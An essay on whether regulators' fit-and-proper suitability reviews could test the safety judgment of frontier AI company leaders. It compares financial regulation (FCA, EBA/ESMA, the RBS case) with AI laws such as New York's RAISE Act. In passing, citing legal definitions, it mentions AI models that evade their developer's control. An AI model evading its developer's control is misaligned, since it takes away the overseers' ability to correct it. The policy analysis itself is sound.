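# Can Suitability Reviews Judge an AI Leader's Safety Judgment?

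## What suitability reviews check, and what AI law asks of company leaders

A suitability review, or fit-and-proper test, is a regulator's assessment of whether a person may hold a senior post in a regulated firm, or control one. These reviews are used mainly in finance. For example, before an investment firm in London can appoint a chief executive, the regulator has to approve the individual, and it looks mainly for dishonesty, incompetence and financial trouble. Nobody in the European Union or the United States has to pass such a review to run a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

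Suppose an official had to approve or reject an AI developer's proposed chief executive. New York's AI safety law shows how much harm could be at stake. The text printed by the New York State Senate (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user.

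An official reviewing a candidate with no convictions, no debts and fifteen years in the industry would most like to know what that person will do when the safety team asks for a three-month delay and a competitor is about to launch. The answer depends on the candidate's safety judgment, which is the ability to notice serious hazards, weigh them under uncertainty, act on that assessment despite pressure, and revise it when evidence changes. Ordinary suitability reviews were not designed to assess this ability, though parts of them come closer than one might expect.

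### How a review runs

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, publishes its criteria in a part of its handbook called FIT. Under the FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel* (2026), a firm must satisfy itself that its candidate is fit and proper before it applies to the FCA. It should check for criminal convictions where possible, contact previous employers, and compare the candidate's knowledge and experience with the specific job. FCA staff may then discuss the application informally with the firm and keep notes of the conversation.

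By statute, the FCA may approve a candidate only if it is satisfied that the candidate is fit, so doubt counts against the candidate. This would matter a lot in AI, where there is likely to be little evidence of how any one person handles catastrophic risk.

The Guernsey Financial Services Commission's *Fit and Proper Persons* (2024) lists how the regulator assesses candidates: an online personal questionnaire completed by the candidate, notifications from licensed firms, supervisory work that may include meetings with directors and senior managers, public information, and enquiries to third parties such as other regulators. Most of this is paperwork and cross-checking. Interviews tend to be optional. The New York banking superintendent, for instance, may call an applicant's officers and directors in for conferences under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 3 § 109.3*, unless they can show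 undue hardship.

The regulator then approves or refuses the application. UK law also allows approval with conditions or for a limited period, and a refused applicant can take the case to a tribunal.

Firms must keep assessing the people they have put forward after they are approved. The FCA expects firms to judge each person against the job he or she is doing at the time, using an up-to-date job description. A firm that comes to think there are grounds for withdrawing an approval must notify the FCA, which can withdraw it. Reviewers assessing a candidate before appointment have to rely on the person's career in other posts, references and the candidate's own answers, while later reviews can look at what the person funded, delayed or ignored in the job itself. This later evidence is more informative about a trait like safety judgment, but it becomes available only once the person is in charge.

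In the UK, the FCA itself approves the holders of designated senior management functions, which include the chief executive, the other executive directors and the chair. An ordinary non-executive director, who sits on the board without running the business, usually holds no such function, so the firm does the assessment. The firm also certifies more junior staff whose jobs could do serious harm. This division of labour is part of the Senior Managers Regime, which also assigns named responsibilities to individuals. The board must also be collectively suitable, which means the firm must ensure that its directors together know enough to understand its activities.

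Someone who buys a large stake in a UK bank needs approval as a controller, even if they never take a job there. New York's rule for mortgage bankers, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 3 § 103.4*, requires the directors, three most senior executives and principal stockholders of a corporate applicant to each complete a personal history questionnaire and sign a form authorising the release of information about them. The founder of an AI company can hold decisive voting power with or without the title of chief executive, so a review confined to managers would miss a controlling shareholder who overrules them.

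### What the reviewer looks for

The FCA names three considerations as the most important.

Honesty, integrity and reputation has by far the longest list. It covers criminal convictions, adverse findings in civil cases, disciplinary proceedings, breaches of regulatory standards, justified complaints, dismissals and forced resignations, disqualification as a director, and management roles in businesses that became insolvent while the person was there or within a year of their leaving. It also covers criticism of any business the person has been involved with, including criticism a regulator made in private. No entry automatically disqualifies a person. If a person has a conviction, the FCA weighs the seriousness of the offence, the person's explanation, its relevance to the proposed role, the time since and any evidence of rehabilitation.

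The criteria for competence and capability are much shorter. The FCA asks whether the person meets its training requirements, has shown suitability through experience and training, and has enough time for the job. To assess financial soundness, it looks at unpaid court judgments, bankruptcy and arrangements with creditors. It does not count modest means against anyone or normally ask for a statement of assets.

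The imaginary AI executive would pass these checks. Nearly every item depends on a record left by a court, an employer, a regulator or a creditor. The method works tolerably well where misconduct is common enough to leave such records, but an executive who has consistently underrated a hazard that has not yet killed anyone leaves none.

Parts of the FCA's criteria could extend to safety judgment. The last entry on its integrity list concerns whether the person has been candid with regulators and shows a "readiness and willingness" to comply with their requirements. A reviewer has to infer this disposition, but it is a disposition towards rules, and somebody can follow every rule while misjudging a danger that no rule yet covers. The FCA also considers the firm's activities and treats its criteria as guidance that cannot be exhaustive. A regulator with similar powers over AI could therefore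 argue that handling catastrophic risk is part of competence for that particular job.

The Guernsey Financial Services Commission comes closer to testing judgment. Its assessors consider whether a candidate understands the risks of the business model and whether the candidate's employment history demonstrates "soundness of judgement". They also look for past conduct that casts doubt on it. The phrase appears twice in the Commission's short note, without a definition, scale or example. It first appears under probity, next to integrity, although an honest person can have bad judgment. Bank supervisors in the EU have gone further and look at a director's independence of mind, meaning the capacity to reach one's own view and challenge colleagues. The Guernsey note shows that a regulator can put the word "judgement" in an official test, but not that anyone has worked out how to apply it.

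### What AI law requires of leaders, as of December 2026

AI legislation has mostly gone another way. It places duties on the company and leaves the choice of people to the company.

The EU's AI Act places its obligations for the most capable general-purpose models on the "provider", the business that develops a model and places it on the market. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Companies may sign the general-purpose AI code of practice of July 2025 to show compliance. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to define who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the organisation, including the management body in both its supervisory and executive roles. They also commit to give those people adequate resources and to promote a healthy risk culture. The company chooses who holds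 these responsibilities, and no EU official approves the choice.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports and share a definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 mentions officers and directors only as recipients of information. A large developer must run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and share what it receives with them at least quarterly. This could help a future reviewer, because an executive who has read those reports cannot easily claim ignorance, but the requirement does not test the executive.

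New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, puts AI developers under a financial regulator. It applies in full to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, these companies must publish and comply with a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The framework must describe "internal governance practices", but the Act doesn't require any particular post, qualification or board committee. The developer pays any penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation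 and $3 million for each later one.

The overseer is a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which succeeded the Banking Department and collects personal history questionnaires from mortgage bankers. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Its rules resemble banking practice only slightly, in the ownership disclosure they require. The codified section, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more, or did so in the preceding five years. For a publicly traded developer the threshold is 50 per cent, which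 few shareholders in listed companies reach. The developer must also name three contacts for official enquiries, and renew the statement every two years or when ownership or other material facts change.

This resembles a licence, since operating without the filing is unlawful. But the section does not let the office reject a developer because of who appears on the list. It also does not require the names of the chief executive or the directors unless they own enough shares. The office can prescribe what further information the statement must contain and make rules on additional reporting, so it could perhaps ask for more about the people in charge. To let the office reject a person, though, New York would probably need new legislation. It would also need staff. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) dates that first appointment to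 September.

Illinois follows in 2027 with SB 315, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

The arrangement that most resembles licensing comes from a federal executive order, not a statute. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June 2026, directed agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models would work with the government under a voluntary framework. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance.

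What followed, as described in the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. In July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, was still asking basic questions in the autumn, including which models the framework covers, in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), written for the legal publication Lawfare.

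Conner works for an advocacy organisation hostile to this administration, but others share his diagnosis. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the AI publication Transformer, called the June action the worst version of a licensing regime, "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves AI releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). An analysis in Just Security pointed out that the order could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress. These positions are compatible, because the law requires no licence, but a developer that watched what happened to Anthropic would still be unwise to launch against the government's wishes.

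The process, whatever it is called, clears or holds back models. The published order focuses on a system's cyber capabilities, and the known interventions concerned particular releases and who could have access to them. No public criterion makes release depend on an executive's honesty, competence or judgment. Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot rule out that officials' opinions of a company's leaders play some part, and both Conner and Transformer cite the administration's quarrel with Anthropic as a reason for suspicion. Such unacknowledged opinions would still be very different from a suitability review, which has stated criteria, a named candidate and a route of appeal.

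The EU, California and New York laws do not vet individuals, and neither does the federal arrangement, judging by its published terms. The leading reform proposals of 2026 do not call for such vetting either. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as converging on similar published proposals, which all include outside testing of AI systems. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold each developer's published safety framework to minimum standards. The Center for American Progress asks Congress for a statutory process, with court review, for temporarily restricting a dangerous model. No proposal to test AI executives personally has drawn comparable attention, though an article or consultation response may well contain one.

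## What safety judgment is, and how it differs from honesty, skill and caution

A leader can fail at any one of the four parts of safety judgment (noticing hazards, weighing them, acting under pressure and revising) while doing well at the other three. One chief executive never hears that a model behaved strangely in testing. Another hears but dismisses the report. A third takes the report as seriously as it deserves but launches the model anyway because investors expect it. A fourth makes a sensible decision in March but still defends it in September, after new tests have contradicted the old ones.

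Researchers who study hazardous industries have examined parts of safety judgment under other names. *Nip it in the bud*, a paper on safety performance, uses "vigilant leadership" to mean getting staff to search for threats and to pay more attention to possible problems than to past achievements. A chief executive hears about most problems from other people. In *Safety Intelligence*, Fruhen, Mearns and colleagues asked 76 safety directors and managers in European air traffic management what kind of chief executive would be ideal for safety. Social competence, mostly listening, made up 16% of the answers, and safety knowledge made up 15%. These are opinions about an ideal from people whose job depends on the boss listening to them, so they are weak evidence about what prevents accidents.

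The closest existing idea to safety judgment is "chronic unease", a constant wariness about risk. Fruhen, Flin and McLeod (2014) identified five components from nine articles: pessimism, a propensity to worry, vigilance, "requisite imagination" and flexible thinking. In *‘Chronic unease’ for safety in senior managers*, Fruhen and Flin (2016) interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy sector, and flexible thinking came up most often. Vigilance and imagination help with noticing, and flexible thinking helps with revising. Worry and pessimism fit less well, because someone who expects the worst of every project will be right about the dangerous ones without being able to tell them from the rest.

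The managers described unease as good for safety but bad for business and for themselves. This partly explains why a leader might see a danger clearly and still not act. Public statements of concern don't guarantee that a leader will act, either. *When technology awakens willingness but stalls action* distinguishes managers' outward displays of commitment to safety from their internal priorities, such as whether they fund safety and regularly include it on the strategic agenda.

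### An honest failure: Royal Bank of Scotland

Integrity is the easiest trait to separate from judgment, because there is a well-documented case. In 2007, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) led a consortium in a €71 billion contested takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and paid for its share mainly with debt. RBS failed a year later, in October 2008, and the UK government injected £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse.

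The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, investigated and reported in *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) that the information ABN AMRO supplied about itself in April 2007 amounted to "two lever arch folders and a CD". The 17 directors knew how little they had seen, and none proposed stopping. The chief executive, Fred Goodwin, warned the board that carrying out the deal would be risky, but the FSA's reviewers found no sign that the board had analysed in any depth the deal's effect on the bank's capital and liquidity. In July a court ruling allowed ABN AMRO to sell LaSalle, an American bank that had been important to the bid, but RBS carried on. The consortium kept the total price the same and raised the cash share from 79% to 93%, and RBS counted on the proceeds from LaSalle to pay down the extra debt.

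So the board noticed some hazards, weighed them badly and passed up at least one good chance to reconsider. It is hard to know whether anyone also failed to act on a private worry because, as the FSA observed, minutes typically record decisions and seldom the disagreements behind them.

The reviewers tried to avoid hindsight but admitted that the scale of the crisis made this difficult. They still judged the board's decision-making on ABN AMRO defective at the time, and thought critics could reasonably call the bid "a gamble".

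The FSA punished nobody for it. After more than 50 interviews and a review of over 20,000 documents, it concluded that no individual's lack of integrity had caused the bank's bad decisions. Johnny Cameron, who ran the investment banking division, agreed to take no further full-time job in financial services, but he admitted no breach and the FSA made no finding of one. The investigation did not prove that anyone was dishonest, which is slightly weaker than showing that everyone was honest.

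The FSA had to prove personal culpability before it could sanction a bank's directors, meaning conduct that was deliberate or that fell below a reasonable standard in the circumstances of the time. Poor decisions or the bank's failure were not enough, because the law contained no strict liability. The FSA could punish an error of commercial judgment only if the processes behind the decision were clearly deficient or the decision itself was clearly outside what someone might consider reasonable.

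The takeover met neither condition. The board had met often and taken legal advice. No code specified how much a bidder must find out about its target, and contested takeovers usually go ahead on limited information. The FSA's lawyers also could not say that a fuller investigation would have changed the decision. Many of ABN AMRO's assets resembled RBS's own, and RBS was not expecting large losses on those either.

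That reasoning applies to punishment, whereas a suitability review decides whether a person should get a job. When the FSA announced that it would take no action, it added that the competence of RBS individuals "can, and will" count in any future applications to work at regulated firms. A regulator may lack the grounds to fine a banker and still have good reason to hesitate before approving him to run another bank, particularly where the law makes doubt count against the candidate.

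### Whether judgment is only competence

The FSA's use of the word "competence" raises an objection to a separate test of safety judgment. If running an AI developer requires weighing catastrophic risks, a leader who weighs them badly lacks a skill that the post requires. Existing reviews already cover competence, so "safety judgment" would add only a new name.

The RBS case counts against a narrow version of this, in which competence means the right experience and a good career. The directors had both, and the FSA's reviewers thought the board looked "adequately strong" on paper. Some interviewees recalled that Goodwin's grasp of detail was so good that it was sometimes hard to raise general concerns without detailed facts to support them, so his skill may have made the board's judgment worse. The reviewers also wondered whether too few directors had deep experience of both core banking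 and trading, which makes the evidence less clear. But they were far from certain that more expertise would have led to more challenge, since many industry experts shared the same mistaken assumptions.

Some psychological evidence also comes from *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020), which reviewed research using six kinds of task, including one that tests whether people abandon a bad investment after sinking money into it. Overall scores correlate moderately with fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. But adults with higher scores also report fewer misfortunes such as bankruptcy, even after researchers control for intelligence and social background. Motivation, emotion regulation and experience seem to contribute.

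Resistance to sunk costs depends less on intelligence than the ability to apply decision rules does. It is also a quality one would want in an executive who has just spent a fortune training a model that turns out to be dangerous. But the research covered students, adolescents and ordinary adults, not people running large companies. It also treats good decision-making as a form of competence, as the title says. The research shows that intelligence is not enough for good decision-making, which answers only the cruder form of the objection.

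Aristotle argues in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that someone who errs on purpose is preferable to someone who errs by mistake in an art, but worse in practical wisdom. A pianist who plays a wrong note on purpose is still a good pianist. A chief executive who correctly concludes that a release is too dangerous, but approves it to please investors, does not show good judgment just by having done the analysis properly.

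I think the objection is about half right. Noticing and weighing hazards are largely skills, and a regulator could assess them as competence for the particular post without needing a new legal criterion. Acting under pressure is different, since a candidate can know the right answer and fail to follow it. Andrew Likierman, a former dean of London Business School, allows for both in the school's *The secrets of better judgement*, where he defines judgment as a combination of "personal qualities" with relevant knowledge and experience. A reviewer who checked only knowledge and experience would miss the personal qualities.

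### A release decision with numbers

Risk appetite is harder to separate from judgment, because both affect the same decisions. Suppose that releasing a model brings 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the expected harm is 1,000 × *p*, so release is worth it only if *p* is below about 0.1%.

Three leaders consider the same model:

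| Leader | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Cost of catastrophe | Expected cost of release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 1,000 | 0.5 | Release |
| B | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | Decline |
| C | 0.05% | 10,000 | 5 | Decline |

A and C agree about the facts but choose differently, because C regards a catastrophe as ten times worse than A does. B makes the same choice as C, and even arrives at the same expected loss, but disagrees with C about the facts.

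If the evidence available at the time supported a chance of 0.05%, A and C both assessed the hazard correctly and differ only in their values. B made a safer decision than A, but only by overestimating the hazard tenfold, and gave up a release that was worthwhile by B's own values. If the evidence supported 0.5%, A made a serious mistake. C underestimated the danger just as badly and escaped the consequences only because C gives so much weight to avoiding catastrophe.

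A fourth leader, D, releases the model because a competitor is about to launch, and never asks anyone for an estimate. From outside, D looks exactly like A. A reviewer who sees only the decision therefore cannot tell whether leaders differ in what they believe, what they value or how much care they took.

Watching what they do when the evidence changes would help. If new tests raise the estimate to 0.2%, A should stop, whereas D has no estimate to revise and will probably carry on. If B learns from the tests that the chance is only 0.05%, B should release, but C should wait to release until the chance falls below 0.01%.

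One reason for a regulator to prefer C is that the people who would die in a catastrophe have no say in the decision. Adair Turner, then the FSA's chairman, made a related argument about banks in his foreword to the RBS report. When an ordinary company takes a bad risk, its shareholders bear most of the loss, but a failed bank harms taxpayers and the wider economy, so society has an interest in how bankers balance risk against return. This argument is at least as strong for a technology that could kill people outside the company.

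But it supports a limit on risk that applies to every developer, whoever runs it. A reviewer could then ask whether a candidate would respect that limit even when it was inconvenient. Rejecting A for valuing catastrophe at 1,000, when no rule sets that figure, would penalize a preference as if it were poor judgment.

In real decisions, leaders often don't state their figures or their risk appetite. RBS's 2006 board evaluation recorded directors' view that the board needed to state its risk appetite. So it's still hard to say how far the board misjudged the danger of the takeover and how far it was willing to accept that danger.

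### Good luck and bad luck

RBS had successfully taken a similar risk before, when it bought NatWest, a British bank. That bid was also hostile, and Cameron told investigators that RBS had done no due diligence. Almost all of the many surprises that followed were pleasant, which he thought "lulled us into a sense of complacency". At the time, people considered the purchase a masterstroke and a sign of Goodwin's exceptional skill. A suitability review in 2006 that relied on his record would probably have counted it heavily in his favour.

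These two bids show how hard it is to separate judgment from luck. The same bank made both hostile bids with little information about the target, and one was a triumph while the other was a disaster. The results differed far more than the quality of the decisions. The second bid also ran into one of the largest financial crises on record, so its result makes the bank's judgment look worse than it was, much as the NatWest result had made it look better. Outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result instead of by what was known when it was made, can therefore make a leader look either better or worse than they deserve.

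Bad judgment seems harder to identify after a failure than Likierman suggests. He says that bad judgment is obvious when things go wrong, while good judgment is harder to identify. The failure of RBS was obvious, but the FSA needed a lengthy investigation to separate bad judgment from bad luck, and it acknowledged that readers could reasonably interpret some of the evidence differently.

Rare catastrophes make the problem much worse. If a leader releases ten models, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that none occurs. The leader would then look experienced and safe, even though each release carried five times the risk allowed in the example above.

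### The argument for testing judgment

The case for adding safety judgment to a suitability review rests on four premises:

1. Leaders' choices affect the risk of catastrophe.
2. Honest and able people can choose badly.
3. An observer can tell good safety judgment from bad before the harm occurs.
4. A regulator can do this fairly.

Premise 1 needs evidence. Someone has to approve a release, but another person in the same job, with the same investors and competitors, might have made the same decision. Evidence from other industries is encouraging. Fruhen and colleagues cite accident investigations that traced failures to senior management, including the inquiry into the 2002 mid-air collision near Überlingen, which killed 71 people. They also cite two meta-analyses in which workers' perceptions of management's commitment to safety were among the parts of safety climate most strongly related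 to safety performance.

None of this evidence comes from AI companies, and perceptions of commitment are not a direct measure of the quality of a chief executive's decisions. The RBS report also blames weak global capital rules and poor supervision, not only the bank's leaders. I think the premise holds for AI developers, where a few people can approve or delay a release, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

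**Premise 2** is conceptual if it means only that honest, able people can make bad decisions. Honesty and ability do not logically rule them out, and RBS is a plausible real example. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer affects whether a new test is worthwhile. If nearly all dangerous decisions came from dishonest or incompetent people, the existing criteria would be enough.

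**Premise 3** is empirical and, I think, the weakest. RBS was an unplanned test of it. FSA supervisors identified Goodwin's assertive style as a possible risk as early as 2003, four years before the ABN AMRO bid. They worried that a dominant chief executive might face too little challenge, and in 2004 they considered ordering an independent review of the bank's controls. They dropped the idea partly because a group of directors assured them that the board did challenge him, citing an electronic banking proposal that had not gone ahead.

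In October 2006 the supervisors closed the issue. They cited a new chairman and finance director, the directors' experience, and an oral report from RBS that a review of its board had been positive. They never received the board's full set of management information, and RBS resisted private one-to-one meetings with most of its non-executive directors. The bank's own evaluation in December 2005 had recorded that a quarter of the directors did not think the board's review of strategic issues was satisfactory.

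The supervisors spotted something years in advance and then talked themselves out of it, which can be read as a success or a failure. Either way, they had identified a risk factor, which is weaker evidence than an example of bad judgment. Many large companies have forceful chief executives, as the FSA recognised, and a single failed bank cannot show how often a similar warning would have been a false alarm. Better access might have helped. A separate and harder question is whether anyone can measure judgment about rare catastrophes well enough for a review.

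Turner suggested that the directors of a failed bank could be automatically banned from senior financial jobs unless they showed that they had actively identified, opposed and tried to correct the causes of the failure. This would avoid the need for prediction. The rule might deter bank directors, but removing people after a failure is not much use against a catastrophe that kills thousands.

**Premise 4** raises both a conceptual question and an empirical one. What counts as fair is partly a matter of principle. Reviewers should judge people by what they could have known at the time and by the standards that existed then, which is why the FSA declined to apply new standards to RBS retrospectively. An AI regulator would need to say in advance what it expected of a leader, such as what evidence to obtain before a release and when to reopen a decision. Only evidence can settle whether officials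 could then apply those expectations consistently, without favouring people whose opinions they shared.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A regulator might be able to assess safety judgment fairly and still do more good by putting the same effort into reviewing the company's testing and decision procedures. The argument needs a further premise, that the benefits of reviewing individuals outweigh the drawbacks, including turning away good candidates by mistake.

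## How far bank regulators already assess judgment

Bank supervisors in the EU already try to assess something close to judgment. They use joint guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which sets common standards for the EU's bank supervisors, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), its counterpart for investment markets. The guidelines cover honesty, knowledge and available time, as well as whether a director will stand up to colleagues. An annex of relevant skills includes an entry headed "Judgement".

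The current version has applied since 31 December 2021, a date EBA (2021) announced in July of that year. ESMA and EBA (2026) published a revised draft in February 2026, after a change in EU banking law. *Consultation Papers on the suitability package*, by EBA officials Bouzemarene and Steinbach-Shmeljov (2026), gives the end of February 2027 as the target for the final text, so the 2021 version still applies. Under both versions, the bank assesses its own directors first, and the supervisor then makes its own assessment.

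### Willingness to challenge colleagues

EBA and ESMA's *Final report on Guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members*, which contains the 2021 text, describes independence of mind as a "pattern of behaviour" that directors show mainly in board discussions and decisions. Every director needs it, including the chief executive. It differs from formal independence, which means having no present or recent ties to the bank that could sway a director's judgement. Someone with no such ties may still stay silent in meetings, and the guidelines acknowledge that such a person might lack the necessary behavioural skills.

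The assessor looks at conflicts of interest and three behavioural skills. In the 2021 text, these skills are the "courage, conviction and strength" to assess and challenge other directors' proposals, the ability to ask the executives questions, and the ability to resist groupthink.

In the marked-up version of the EBA's *Draft Joint Guidelines on the assessment of the suitability of members* (2026), the regulators propose deleting the words about courage. A director would instead need to be able to present views, discuss strategy, challenge proposals "effectively, critically and independently", and act independently. The draft keeps the wording on questioning executives and resisting groupthink.

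The new wording is easier to apply. A supervisor can find out whether a director presents views and questions proposals, but would struggle to judge how much courage the director has. But courage was the closest the guidelines came to the third part of safety judgment, acting on an assessment despite pressure. A director who argues against a product launch, then votes for it because investors are impatient, has still shown an ability to present views. The requirement to "act in an independent manner" might catch this failure, but the draft gives no example of what would count as acting independently.

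Both versions tell assessors to consider the person's past and ongoing behaviour, particularly inside the bank. This works best for a director seeking another term. For an outsider, the assessor must rely on what happened on other boards, whose minutes are usually confidential and, as the FSA noted at RBS, seldom record disagreements.

A director who opposes every safety delay against the wishes of the rest of the board has as much independence of mind as one who fights for the delays. This helps a regulator worried about rewarding opinions, because it can assess how directors argue without taking a side. But a candidate could pass this part of the review and still be consistently wrong about danger.

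### The skill called judgement

The annex to the 2026 draft lists sixteen skills, including judgement. ESMA and EBA describe someone with judgement as able to weigh data and different courses of action, reach a logical conclusion, and recognise the essential issues. Such a person also looks beyond their own area of responsibility, especially when problems "may jeopardise the continuity of the undertaking".

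This definition covers a good deal of what safety judgment requires, and other entries in the annex cover more of it:

| Part of safety judgment | Closest skills in the annex | What the annex leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing hazards | External awareness (following developments inside and outside the firm); judgement (looking beyond one's own area) | Searching for dangers that nobody has reported |
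| Weighing them under uncertainty | Judgement (comparing courses of action); strategic acumen (using scenarios and taking account of risks) | How to treat outcomes that are very unlikely and very bad |
| Acting despite pressure | Stress resistance (performing consistently under pressure); persuasiveness (standing firm) | Refusing something profitable |
| Revising when evidence changes | Sense of responsibility (capacity to learn); leadership (being receptive to criticism) | Reversing a decision already made |

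The phrase about continuity refers specifically to danger to the firm. A director who protects a large bank usually protects depositors and taxpayers as well. But an AI developer's model might help someone kill many strangers while the developer stayed in business. A regulator that copied this definition for AI would need to add harm to people outside the company.

The most striking entry is "Customer and quality-oriented", which calls for directors to withhold consent from developing and marketing products when they cannot gauge the risks properly because they do not understand the "architecture, principles or basic assumptions". The drafters presumably had complicated financial products in mind, but the requirement could also apply to frontier AI models. Nobody fully understands how these models work internally, so a strict reading would stop almost every release. An AI regulator would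 have to decide how much understanding is enough, perhaps by listing the test results a leader must have seen and be able to explain.

Other entries favor the opposite qualities, and Fred Goodwin of RBS might have scored well on three of them. Decisiveness means acting promptly, loyalty includes defending the company's interests, and persuasiveness includes having a strong personality.

The annex has no scale, pass mark or order of priority that would settle such conflicts, so EU regulators have defined judgement without setting how much of it a director needs. Banks "should consider using" the list, taking the particular job into account, and they may add to it. One bank could therefore centre its assessment on judgement while another barely mentions it, and both could reasonably claim to have followed the guidelines.

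### Knowledge of new risks

The guidelines are more demanding about knowledge. An assessor should look beyond degrees and years of service to what the candidate did, in what kind of business and with what decision-making powers. Directors also need an up-to-date understanding of the bank's risks, including those in areas a colleague runs.

The list of relevant risks has grown. The 2021 text already included environmental, social and governance risks. In the new draft, EBA and ESMA add information technology risks to the experience that assessors consider for each director. For the board as a whole, they add the requirements of the EU's AI Act and of its regulation on digital operational resilience, which covers how financial firms withstand technical failures and attacks. Boards would also need to understand their bank's effects on the world over the short, medium and long term, and to have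 experience of building a culture of "probing and challenging" decisions. Under a separate provision, banks are to train directors in how the bank uses AI.

These additions set a useful precedent. Regulators decided that a class of risk had become important and added it to the suitability criteria without waiting for it to cause a bank to fail. An AI regulator could similarly require a developer's directors to understand how a model might help someone make a biological weapon, or how it might evade its developer's control.

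The precedent is limited, though, because the AI provisions concern banks as users of AI, and the main one is about knowing what a statute requires. A director can know the AI Act thoroughly and still underestimate the danger of a particular model.

A less prominent provision comes closer to assessing judgment. When a bank assesses its board, ESMA and EBA want it to consider whether the board has shown "through its decisions" a sufficient understanding of money laundering risks and of environmental, social and governance risks. The bank should also consider whether the board managed those risks appropriately, including by correcting problems. The evidence is the directors' decisions rather than their training. Replacing money laundering with catastrophic AI risk would give a plausible first draft of a test for an AI developer's board.

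That test applies to the board collectively. Directors may specialise, but the rules on collective suitability require enough knowledgeable members in each area "to allow a discussion of decisions". Banks normally apply the criteria separately to the executives and to the directors who oversee them, so that a well-informed management team cannot make up for overseers who are unable to question it. Banks can record the results in a matrix of people and subjects. A gap in the board's knowledge does not necessarily make any one director unsuitable.

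By this standard, an AI developer with only one safety specialist on its board would probably fall short, because no other director could discuss safety with that person on equal terms. Adding two more specialists would fix the gap in knowledge but do less to make the board willing to act, since directors who understand a danger can still defer to the chief executive and outvote a colleague who doesn't.

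### Interviews and second looks

The European Central Bank (ECB) decides whether directors of the euro area's largest banks are suitable. Under its *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021), it normally interviews candidates for the most important appointments, in particular new chief executives and chairs of the banks at the head of large groups. It interviews other candidates when it sees a reason to, and it can hold a further interview about a specific concern. Supervisors can use an interview to ask how a candidate handled a difficult decision and press for details that a questionnaire would probably miss, although the answers may not predict the candidate's later decisions.

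The 2026 draft would have supervisors throughout the EU use interviews at large banks where appropriate, especially where they have material doubts about someone. Supervisors could also attend board meetings as observers. This is an obvious way to look for independence of mind if that means a pattern of behaviour in board discussions. But directors may act differently when they know a supervisor is watching, and the supervisor may attend for a year without seeing the board face a decision that is both risky and tempting.

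Under the draft, a significant bank should reassess its directors at least once a year, and other banks at least every two years. Banks should reassess a director sooner if new facts might affect the director's suitability. Among other things, the bank should examine how well information reaches the board, whether the board followed up recommendations from the risk and compliance staff, and whether one person or a small group dominates decisions, as FSA supervisors once worried was happening at RBS.

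Supervisors must also look again when their ongoing work turns up material new facts. The draft sets out how a failing by a bank can count against an individual:

1. The supervisor finds that the bank broke a regulatory requirement.
2. Job descriptions, records of who was responsible for what, and board minutes help to identify the directors answerable for it.
3. The supervisor asks whether a director failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take "to prevent, remedy or stop the breach".
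4. If so, this can support a finding that the director is no longer suitable.

The ECB's guide likewise allows serious findings about a bank to bear on the directors who were responsible for the area concerned.

Suppose an AI regulator discovered that a developer had released a model after it failed a test in the developer's own published safety framework, which the law required it to follow. The regulator could ask which executives saw the results, who had the power to delay the release, and what each of them did. An executive who objected in writing and was overruled should be judged more favorably than one who never opened the file, but a review limited to convictions and debts would treat them the same.

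However, this procedure begins with a broken rule, and the board of RBS broke none by bidding for ABN AMRO. The draft's broader provision on material new facts might still let the supervisor reassess a director after a lawful but reckless decision, but the supervisor would find it harder to explain what the director should have done instead.

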